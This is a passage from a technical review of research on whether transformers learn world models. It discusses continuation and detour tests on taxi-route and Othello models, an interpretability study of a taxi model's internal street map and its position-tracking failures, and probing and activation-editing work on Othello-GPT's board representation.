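| Noisy shortest routes, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest routes, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
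| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors are at most 0.05. The columns give the probability of replacement at each step, so even a 1% rate affects many routes. The average shortest route has about 38 turns, so the chance that none is replaced is $0.99^{38}$, or about 68%. The shortest-route model's scores of 69% and 66% are close to this, which suggests that a single forced turn usually ruined a route. The noisy routes average 52 turns, and the same calculation gives 59%, which is between the noisy-route model's two scores.

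These two models are fragile in this way, but their training data did little to prevent it. A forced wrong turn usually means the route is no longer the shortest between its endpoints, and the first training set would never contain such a route. Simulated traffic allowed some alternatives, but each was still the shortest route under some pattern of delays.

The random-walk model was trained on wandering routes, and it performed well until the experimenters replaced most of its turns. At a replacement rate of 75%, it completed 74% of routes with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones. A route can fail because the model turns into a street that doesn't exist or because it produces the end token somewhere other than the destination, so the scores combine errors about the streets with errors about where to stop.

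Popular accounts of the experiment tended to merge the three models. In MIT's 2024 news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Keyon Vafa describes accuracy falling from nearly 100% to 67% when 1% of streets were closed. That drop matches the shortest-route model's result, although the published test replaced turns rather than closing streets. The article also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk model still completed at least 93% of its routes when half of its turns were forced.

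### Othello games from random and championship play

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. For the compression test, they simulated 1,000 random games and chose boards that at least two different games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards come from the opening, but the sampled continuations run to the end of the game.

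| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-play model's compression score is strong evidence of consistency, because a pair of openings passes only if the model allows all of the sampled moves, which number well over a thousand. The championship model failed on almost every pair. The test boards all came from random games, so they were again unfamiliar input for a model trained on purposeful data.

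The two models differed just as sharply on the detour test. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of moves, the championship model completed 66% of games legally with random replacements and 70% with adversarial ones. When they replaced 10%, those figures fell to 5% and 1%. The random-play model never fell below 96%, even with half of its moves replaced.

Without detours, both models completed every game legally. This is surprising for the championship model, because Li and colleagues had found that 5.17% of its top predictions in held-out games were illegal. At that rate, if errors were independent and equally likely at every move, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of illegal moves. The model probably repeated a single game, because it always played its top prediction from the same starting position, and that game happened to be legal. If so, its perfect score without detours is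 weak evidence of how often it plays legally.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues gave seating puzzles to eight chatbots from 2023–24. One of them, GPT-4, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall.

### Why random play may teach more of the rules

In both domains, the models trained on random-play data did better on the continuation tests than those trained on purposeful data. In the MIT article, Vafa attributes this to the wider range of moves in the random data. Random Othello players make "even the bad moves championship players wouldn’t make", so their games include examples of what happens after a bad move.

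Random play also changes what the model has to predict. If a player chooses uniformly among four legal moves, the best prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/4 and every other move zero. The model can't make that prediction without distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. Training on purposeful play does little to make a model separate illegal moves from bad ones, as Balogh and Jelasity argued for chess.

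A third advantage is that random play reaches the same state through many different sequences. Purposeful players reach it through a few sensible ones, so a model can often predict the next move from a familiar sequence without working out the state. After more than a few random moves, the model usually has no familiar continuation to copy.

The 2024 experiments cannot show how much each of these advantages contributes, because the random training sets were also larger. The difference was especially large in Othello, where the random-play model trained on 20 million games and the championship model on about 112,000. With more games, the championship model might have learned more of the rules.

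The taxi data allow a better comparison because the noisy-route and random-walk models have the same architecture and 1.5 billion parameters each. Vafa and colleagues trained the noisy-route model on its data five times and the random-walk model on its data once, for totals of about 8.4 billion and 4.7 billion tokens. The noisy-route model still scored 0.05 on compression, while the random-walk model scored 0.50. More training on purposeful routes did not make up for the missing variety, although the random-walk model saw three times as many distinct routes.

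Results from chess suggest that random training data is not always better. Balogh and Jelasity trained one model on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games, then had each play against an opponent that made random legal moves. The model trained on random games made an illegal move in 95.4% of its games, and the other model in 82.3%. Each game began with ten moves from the model's own training data, which may have helped the second model by keeping its games closer to those it was trained on. The test also measures only whether the model's chosen move is legal, and a model can choose a legal move without knowing all the others.

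### From wrong continuations to a wrong map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Every taxi model allowed some illegal turn or disallowed some legal one, so none met the exact definition of recovery. This conclusion is about the models' predictions, so later findings about the networks' internals would not overturn it.

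The paper also attributes the errors to the transformer's world model, which it describes as incoherent. It presents the drawn map as a picture of that model and calls the detour failures "a consequence of their incoherent world models". This inference is open to challenge, because a network with an accurate map can still produce an illegal turn if it tracks its position incorrectly or makes the wrong prediction from the right position. The drawing algorithm uses only the turns, so it draws every such error as a false street.

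*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a human example. Maha has to change course while driving her children home. If she fails to arrive, her map may be inaccurate, but she may also have a perfect map and have been distracted or found every path blocked by construction. Arriving would not prove that she had a map either, since she could have tried every path.

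This objection matters most for the random-walk model, which passed the distinction test almost perfectly and handled most detours. On ordinary routes, a linear probe could read the current intersection from the model's activations with 99% accuracy. In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map in the model's activations, but much weaker maps in the two models trained on shortest routes. For those two models, the original diagnosis may be largely right about the internal map as well.

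## A second analysis of the taxi model: an accurate map, unreliably used

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published a study of the activations inside the random-walk taxi model. The map drawn from this model's routes had been full of false streets, but they concluded that the network contains an accurate map of Manhattan and makes illegal turns mainly because it sometimes fails to track the taxi's location. Using the same methods, they found no comparable map in the two models trained on shortest routes.

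### Reading and changing the taxi's position

For each intersection $i$, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the residual stream over many visits during ordinary rides. Subtracting the average over all intersections gives a direction $u_i$ that represents the intersection. To read the taxi's location in a new ride, they picked the intersection whose mean was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct at 99.7% of about 200,000 positions, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. In another set of held-out rides, which covered 4,497 intersections, it was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the intersections, and on 78% of visits for the worst one.

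Averaging leaves less room than a trained classifier for the reading method to work out the position itself. It can't show that the network uses the position, so Beckmann and colleagues tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are both one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. For example, the destination might be east of X and north of T. After a single move had taken the taxi to X, they edited the activations at layer 11:

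$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

If the network uses this code for position, its top prediction should switch from east to north. It did so in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections and none without an edit. In a larger run, 4,202 intersections could be tested as targets. The edit succeeded in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of them, and at least once for 99.3%. The 94.0% figure is more informative, because an intersection tested in many scenes could succeed once by luck. All of these scenes come from the start of a ride, one move from the goal, so they provide little evidence about harder conditions.

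### Two tests for streets

A street map also has to record which exits each intersection has and where they lead. The exits can be found by applying the network's output layer directly to an intersection's mean activations at layer 31 and counting every direction with a probability above 1% as an exit. This gives exactly the right set of exits for 99.4% of intersections.

To test where the streets lead, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction of one intersection into an otherwise averaged prompt, fed the model a legal move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict, from the activations during a normal ride, which intersection a move that way would reach. The probes were right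 in 89.2% of cases at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

The lower score is arguably the better evidence, because in the first test the network itself has to produce the next intersection. The probe might succeed without using stored streets. Latitude and longitude are also linearly readable from the intersection directions, with an $R^2$ of 0.988 at intersections held out from the fit. A probe could therefore learn to shift the position one block north and pick the nearest intersection, which would often be correct in Manhattan even if the network stored no streets. However, the first test uses an artificial prompt with only one earlier position, and its results can be misleading. As a smaller taxi model trained from step 30,000 to step 300,000, its top-five score on the first test fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, while its score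 on the probe test rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a high score on the first test as sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a network stores streets. The evidence for accurate streets is good, but weaker than the evidence for accurate intersections.

### Keeping track of the position and heading for the goal

The model tracks the taxi's position mostly by relying on its own earlier position estimates, rather than by adding up all the moves since the origin. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position code from all earlier tokens in rides of 27 to 34 moves, the share of current positions they could read fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the most recent estimate brought it back to 60.0%, and keeping the last six brought it to 91.7%. Removing the information about which moves the taxi had made left the share at 99.0%.

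The network also represents the direction from the taxi to its goal, a signal Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass. It occupies a plane in the residual stream, and the angle within the plane gives the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the angle to a chosen bearing, the taxi drove roughly that way over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

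Removing the plane made the network much worse at reaching distant goals but left it able to follow streets. For goals 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, while at least 99.5% of moves remained legal at every distance. Removing a random plane of the same size instead left the share of rides that reached the goal at 94%.

Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. Shifting the activations along it cut the average length of successful routes from 3.72 to 1.26 times that of the shortest route, but the share of rides that reached the goal also fell, from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model had never trained on shortest routes, so its usual detours come more from imitating the random walks in its training data than from an inability to drive directly.

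### How a weak position signal leads to an illegal turn

The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them hold 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48.1 degrees. The directions overlap, which is called superposition, so when the network represents one intersection, the readings for many others rise too.

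Let $T$ be the taxi's true intersection and $\hat u_T$ its direction scaled to length one. After subtracting the overall mean, the activations consist of a position signal of strength $w$ along $\hat u_T$ and a remainder $n$ perpendicular to it. The reading for another intersection $L$, whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ to the true one, is $w\cos\theta + n\cdot\hat u_L$. The reading for $T$ is $w$. The wrong intersection therefore has the higher reading when

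$$n\cdot\hat u_L > w\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

A weaker signal or a smaller angle makes a misreading easier. For a close neighbour with $\cos\theta = 0.65$, the remainder would have to contribute 178 to the wrong reading when the signal is 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals in their repairs. With a signal of 360, it needs to contribute only 126. For an almost unrelated intersection with a cosine of 0.08, the required contribution falls from 468 to 157 as the signal drops from 509 to 171. The remainder typically contributes 56 in mild cases, but with thousands of candidates, some contributions will be much larger.

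*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes the general weakness: the 2025 paper notes that a network can learn to suppress small false readings, but only if the total interference stays within bounds. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues propose that illegal turns come about as follows:

1. The taxi starts far from its goal and wanders, as in the random walks the model trained on. After 60 or more moves it is still at least 20 moves away.
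2. The position signal normally strengthens as a ride gets longer and weakens with distance from the goal. In this combination, which training almost never contained, it drops sharply. Meanwhile, the noise from the remainder grows with the length of the ride.
3. A wrong intersection gets the highest reading, or several wrong ones together become strong enough to matter.
4. The later layers raise the probability of turns that are legal at the wrong intersections, and the model may choose one that does not exist at the true one.

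Only 5.4% of the positions in the analyzed rides were that deep in a ride and that far from the goal, but they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. Interventions support the later steps. When Beckmann and colleagues added the direction of a wrong intersection to healthy activations late in a ride, up to 48% of the model's top predictions became illegal, and all of these illegal turns were legal at the wrong intersection. Adding random directions made at most 12% of top predictions illegal.

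The earlier steps are less well explained. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one weakened the position signal in 86.5% of cases, even though the route so far was the same. Beckmann and colleagues don't know why the network adjusts the signal. They measure the noise but don't trace its source. The noise readings at intersections one to three moves away are only 15% to 25% larger than elsewhere on the map, so the noise isn't mainly confusion with the next block.

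Superposition makes it possible for a wrong intersection to get the highest reading, but overlap alone also doesn't predict how often a model makes this error, called a slip. Beckmann and colleagues examined two narrower random-walk models with 384 dimensions, one of them trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Slips occurred at 1.52% of steps in the large model, 0.56% in the narrow one and 0.24% in the one with the extra objective. Their average nearest-neighbour angles were 48.1, 47.1 and 42.2 degrees, so the model with the most crowded directions slipped least. The narrow models had trained on six times as many tokens, which may have taught them to keep the position signal strong.

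### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the activations just before the turn. They then removed the noise from the position code, leaving the true signal as it was, and measured how much of the probability of illegal turns disappeared:

| Type | Share of illegal turns | State of the position code | Illegal probability removed with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
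| Full corruption | 28.7% | An almost unrelated intersection has the highest reading | 63% |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | A partly overlapping wrong intersection has the highest reading | 80% |
| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is highest, but wrong ones still affect the prediction | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | A signal to stop is active, and the noise is unusually high | 74% |

In another 6.0% of cases, the illegal turns had a combined probability below 0.1%, but the sampler drew one by chance. The remaining 0.5% did not fit any of the types.

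In full corruption, the median signal falls to 171, and the winning intersection shares no legal turns with the true one. The two intersections' directions are almost perpendicular, so their overlap contributes almost nothing. Strengthening the true signal cuts the illegal probability by 75%, more than removing the noise does. The largest group of failures is therefore better described as a weak signal lost in noise than as interference between two similar features.

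Fatal slips fit the interference account best. The median signal is 244, the wrong intersection's direction has a cosine of 0.38 with the true one's, and the two intersections share about a third of their legal turns. Removing only the wrong intersection's contribution cuts the probability of an illegal turn by 55%.

The rule for identifying silent slips is weak because it only requires the illegal turn to be legal at one of the wrong intersections among the 13 highest readings. Such a turn is legal at a random intersection about 32% of the time, so 13 random intersections would nearly always include a match. Better evidence comes from the most active wrong intersection, where the turn is legal in 55% of cases, and from the 90% reduction when the noise is removed.

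Give-up slips occur late in a ride, when the goal is still far away. At that point the network also contains a signal that favours ending the route. Suppressing this signal makes the model less likely to stop but barely affects its illegal turns. The noise that accompanies the signal seems to cause the illegal turns.

### Why many slips do no harm

If the network mistakes one intersection for another, the error affects whether its next move is legal only if the two have different exits. Two intersections may be miles apart and both allow north, south and east, in which case the turns the network predicts are still legal.

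Beckmann and colleagues found that the network stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical sets of legal turns. For 91.4% of intersections, the direction was closer to the mean of its own group than to that of any other group. This figure is somewhat inflated because each mean includes the intersection being scored, so an intersection alone in its group passes automatically. In a stricter comparison, 61.0% of intersections had the same legal turns as the intersection with the closest direction. Geography matters less, although the directions of intersections with the same legal turns overlap more when the intersections are near each other on the map.

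In harmless slips, the wrong direction had a median cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true one, and the typical pair of intersections had the same exits. The earlier position estimates then help the network recover. In the large model, 67.8% of slips ended within five moves.

The grouping may have arisen because putting intersections with the same exits together quickly improves next-token prediction, rather than because it protects against slips. In the smaller model whose training Beckmann and colleagues followed, the activations gave the exact set of exits for 98% of intersections after 3,000 steps, when only 21.8% of intersections passed the 90% reading test. The network apparently learned to separate the intersections within each group later. Vafa and colleagues reported a similar grouping in 2025 as a weakness on new tasks, but here it coexists with accurate positions.

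*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found the same grouping in a transformer trained on random walks through much smaller maps, 4-by-4 grids whose squares had new names in every sequence. In the middle layers, the activations formed a map with readable coordinates. In the last layers, the central squares, which allow all four moves, merged into one cluster, while edge squares clustered by their available moves.

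### The 2024 tests reconsidered

Beckmann and colleagues call the long routes used to draw the map a stress test. In their rerun, the model reached the goal for 81% of pairs and made an illegal turn in only 8.5% of rides. The other failures stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. If the invalid routes from 2024 split among these kinds of failure in the same proportions, fewer than half of them could have added a false street to the map. Yet that map was much worse than the one drawn from the control's routes, 20% of which contained an error.

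The difference may arise because the algorithm fits each false street to the turns that follow it. In the control, those turns still came from a legal route. After the model makes an illegal turn, the taxi has no true position, so even a perfect map cannot determine what should follow. A large share of the false streets may therefore come from predictions made after the first mistake.

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the hardest detour test, which replaces three in four of the model's moves with the legal turn it ranks last. In 10,000 rides, the model stopped at the goal in 63.6%, turned illegally in 25.6% and stopped elsewhere in 10.7%. The 2024 success rate was 51%, with a standard error that implies only about 100 rides. A single forced turn had no distinct effect on the position signal, but many in a row pushed the taxi away from its goal and along routes to which the model assigned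 low probability. Both conditions are associated with a weak signal. Full corruption accounted for 49.0% of the illegal turns, up from 28.7% in the stress test.

On the compression test, the activations identified the right intersection after both routes even for pairs that failed. To find out what went wrong later, Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination:

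| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The same pairs of routes almost always pass when the destination is nearby and mostly fail when it is distant. The number of tokens checked doesn't fully explain this, because the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167 across the last three rows, where the continuations are about equally long. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the model treats the two routes as leading to different places. It still shows that the model's later predictions depend on the route taken, which would not happen if the model had recovered the rules.

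Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the compression score depends largely on how often a model loses track of its position. Their comparison of models casts some doubt on this. The narrow random-walk model loses track about a third as often as the large one and stays on real streets in 96.7% of stress rides, compared with 91.5%, but their compression scores are nearly the same (0.523 and 0.524). Something else must also lower the score, perhaps legal turns whose probabilities fall just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other.

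### Strengthening the position signal

If the later layers can use a correct position, supplying one should prevent errors. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move and reran all three tests:

| Test | Unedited | With the position strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
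| Successful detour rides | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit removes about two thirds of the illegal rides in the stress test, which strongly supports the diagnosis there. Most failures on the other two tests remain, with more than a quarter of detour rides and nearly a third of compression pairs still failing. Some of these failures may have other causes, such as stopping in the wrong place. The edit is also incomplete, since it adds a fixed amount of signal and leaves the noise unchanged, so the remaining failures don't set a limit on how much harm a poor position does.

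The model also could not make this edit by itself, because the experimenters take the true position from outside the network. Training it on long rides that are still far from their goals might be a better repair. Beckmann and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. If their account is right, such training should remove many illegal turns with little change to the map.

### The models trained on shortest routes

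The results for the other two models are very different:

| Measurement | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right exits | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |

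The top row is consistent with the 2024 probe, which read the current intersection with 91% and 92% accuracy in the shortest-route models, because the two results measure accuracy differently. The 2024 figure is an average over all positions in the test routes, so busy intersections count more. The new figure is the share of intersections that pass a 90% accuracy threshold. If every intersection were read correctly on 89% of visits, the average would be 89% and the share would be zero.

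The reading methods also differ. The 2024 probe learned whatever weights best separated the intersections, while the new method only compares activations with averages. On the model trained on exact shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% accuracy with a trained probe and 53.9% with the averages. This model therefore mostly contains the information about the current intersection, but not as one consistent direction per intersection. The 12.7% figure would be a misleading estimate of how often the network's activations lack the taxi's location.

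The intervention results are more damaging. In a separate comparison on the same model, edits along the averaged directions worked in 35.5% of scenes and edits along the probe's directions in only 20.5%, even though the probe was much better at reading the position. Teleportation may be an unfair test for this model. In its training data, the origin and destination fixed the entire route, so the network could rely on those two tokens, which the edit does not change. That would explain the failed edits, but it would also mean that the model's predictions depend more on the route implied by the origin and destination than on a map.

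Both models have the goal compass, with steering errors of 25.8 and 23.2 degrees. They apparently learned which way to head without learning a comparable record of the streets, which is consistent with how they follow ordinary routes almost perfectly but fail badly after detours. The 2024 conclusion that the models lack a coherent map may well be right for these two.

The grid experiments by Baumgartner and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their random-walk model could still complete loops of 4 to 12 moves after the experimenters erased the activations of all earlier direction tokens at layer 8 or later. Models trained to produce shortest paths depended on those tokens in every layer, even after additional training with random walks as context. However, the shortest-path models also had a different task, so the kind of route was not the only difference.

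### Mazes that work as edits but fail as text

Another experiment separates a network's ability to use a map from its ability to build one from the input. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each input lists the open connections between neighbouring squares, separated by semicolons, then gives a start and a target. The model has to write the path between them. The two best models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

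To find the internal map, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the activations at the semicolons after the first layer, they found features that stood for particular connections. They could then switch on the feature for a connection missing from the input and check whether the model's path changed as if the passage were open. Adding connections this way worked better than removing them.

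One of the models, nicknamed Stan, fails when the text lists more connections than its training mazes had. Stan learned a separate encoding for each token position, and the encodings for positions beyond the usual length had little or no training. But when Spies and colleagues kept the text at its normal length and switched on the network's internal representation of an additional connection, Stan behaved correctly in 35% of cases. So the layers that find a path can sometimes handle a maze that the model fails on when the maze is given as text.

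This supports the general claim that a failure on unusual input need not come from the part of the network that holds or uses the map. The parallel with the taxi model is loose, because Stan's errors begin when it reads a long input, whereas the taxi model loses a position it had already computed. With a success rate of 35%, most of the edited mazes also remain unsolved.

### Whether an unreliable map is a world model

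The random-walk model still fails the 2024 definition of recovery, which concerns only a model's predictions. The disagreement is about whether "world model" should refer to what a network predicts or to what it contains.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, argue for judging a network by what its activations represent. They point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. Their definition requires that a simple function can recover the state of the world from the activations, that no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input, and that the state is not a trivial part of the task's output. The world model is causal if changing the representation changes the output accordingly. They accept approximate matches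 and allow for a local world model that applies only to some states of the world.

The taxi model fits this description well on ordinary rides. It fits less well late in a ride with a distant goal, when its representation of the current intersection can be wrong. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out how actions change the state, so their criteria are easier to meet than a definition that also requires the model to represent the streets. The evidence that it represents the streets is somewhat weaker.

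Beckmann and colleagues also appeal to a philosophical standard. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines the idea that a system represents the world through a correspondence between its internal structure and the world's. In the philosophical literature, the system must also exploit that correspondence. Beckmann and colleagues cite teleportation as evidence that the taxi model does. That test shows that the network uses its current position. It is less direct evidence that the network uses the links between intersections, because a network with only the legal exits and the bearing of the goal could often choose the right last move.

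Other networks can contain a map but leave it almost unused. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models random walks over a grid of unrelated words, and the models' activations came to reflect the grid's layout. The models could continue the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although the layout was just as clear in the activations. When the models had to learn a rule such as "move two squares down" from examples, they reached about 40% accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it is readable but plays no causal role in the response. The taxi model's map is not inert, since edits to the position usually change the next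 turn as they should. Its weakness is that the position can be wrong when the network uses the map.

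## Board states and move rules inside Othello models

The random-walk taxi model contains an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained on random Othello games, makes far fewer mistakes, and more studies have examined its internals. Three claims about it need separate evidence: that a probe can read the board from the activations, that the network uses this board to predict legal moves, and that it computes the board by one general rule, as a short program would. Even a network that uses a readable board could compute it from many special-case rules, some of which fail in unusual games. Strong evidence supports the first two claims. Searches for a general rule have mostly found small rules that cover a few squares each.

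### Reading the board

When Li and colleagues retrained the model without any game that opened with C5, it still made almost no errors in such games, so it can't have been recalling whole games. The result is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar boards, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Li and colleagues note that the remaining three quarters of the game tree may still contain some of the test boards. C5 also remained in the training games as a later move.

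To find out what the model did instead of recalling games, they trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the error rates in whichever layer gave the best result:

| Training games | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
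| Random | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control. Its random weights preserve some traces of the moves, so a probe does better than guessing even there. The nonlinear probe barely improved on the linear one on the untrained network, but did much better on the trained networks. This is evidence against the possibility that a powerful probe works out the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

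*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can accurately classify the squares of the board when discs are labelled "mine" if they belong to the player about to move and "yours" if they belong to the opponent, instead of black and white. In the best layer, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

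A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let $r$ be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then the product

$$c = r\,p,$$

where 1 means black. A disc is black when $(r, p)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and white when it is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates these two pairs of points, so a linear probe can't get the colour from a network that stores $r$ and $p$ separately. A probe with a hidden layer can. The nonlinear probe of 2022 was therefore doing some work of its own, but probably only this conversion. The network has a good reason to store $r$, because a move is legal if it encloses the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are. With "mine" and "yours", the same rules serve both players.

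Determining which squares are occupied takes very little computation. Apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer copies information about which squares have been played to the current sequence position. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% after it.

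Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can recover the state from the raw input. A linear function of the input can find the empty squares, so a linear probe that finds them is no evidence of learning. The owners of the discs are harder to recover, because later moves turn discs over. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a baseline that uses who played on each square and how many moves ago, but never simulates a flip. A probe gets credit only for what it adds to this baseline. The claim that the network learned the board is best supported when discs are coded as "mine" and "yours". The board also meets the condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call emergence, which requires that no simple function recover it from the model's output, because many different boards allow the same next moves.

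The 64 probes also share more structure than separate training would require. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from one set of vectors for the squares and another for what a square can contain. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained a version with 56,582 parameters that read the board almost as well as separate linear probes with 98,304 (99.2% against 99.4%). The network therefore represents "mine" in a related way on different squares, though it might still compute who owns each disc by rules that vary between squares.

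### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its representation of the board by editing the activations to change one square. They did this for 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the edited board allowed $N$ moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missing. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59.

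These averages imply that at least 94% of the reachable boards and at least 97% of the unreachable ones had no errors. The list of predictions is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move on it means a legal one is missing, and any board with an error has at least two.

The unreachable boards are the more demanding test, since no training game could have shown the network which moves they allow. Success on them suggests that the network can work out legal moves from a board well beyond its training data. It doesn't test whether the network can work out the board from a sequence of moves, because the experimenters changed the board state inside the network themselves. A network with separate rules for separate lines could also pass, since a move's legality depends only on the lines of discs that run from its square. Each of those lines can appear in training games even when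 the whole board is impossible.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler edit. To change a disc's owner, they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_{\text{mine}}.$$

This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. These results support the linear interpretation of the board more directly than probe accuracy does, since the directions the probe found also control the predictions. Testing for this control is necessary because some chess models contain a board representation that probes can read but that appears to have little effect on the models' moves.

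However, the board state does not explain everything the network does. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the output layer, applied directly to the activations, ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. If the network worked out the legal moves from the board, the board should be readable first. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they allowed errors in up to a tenth of the squares or checked only the squares that made each move legal.

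Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler computations are enough late in the game, when most of the board is full and each remaining empty square is more likely to be legal. Editing the network's board representation still worked after move 30, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the network seems to use both this representation and something else. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the representation is a causal world model but not a causally complete one, which would determine the output alone. They cite this network as a likely mixture of a world model and "brittle heuristics".

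The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because it has another way to predict moves, or uses that other way because it can no longer compute the board accurately. Their labels may explain part of the drop. They treated Black as the player to move at every odd step, but a pass, which the tokens don't mark, makes the same colour move twice in a row. If the network accounted for a pass and the labels did not, a correct board would be scored as wrong from then on.

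A second copy of the board could also explain why edits sometimes fail. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for one after the sixth layer. They removed the two directions that a linear probe uses for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than picking one of three labels at random. The network apparently has no second linear copy at that point, although it could store one nonlinearly or predict moves without using a representation of the board.

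### Other architectures, rules and vocabularies

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, with and without pretraining on text. On the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining did not consistently help and often made the results worse.

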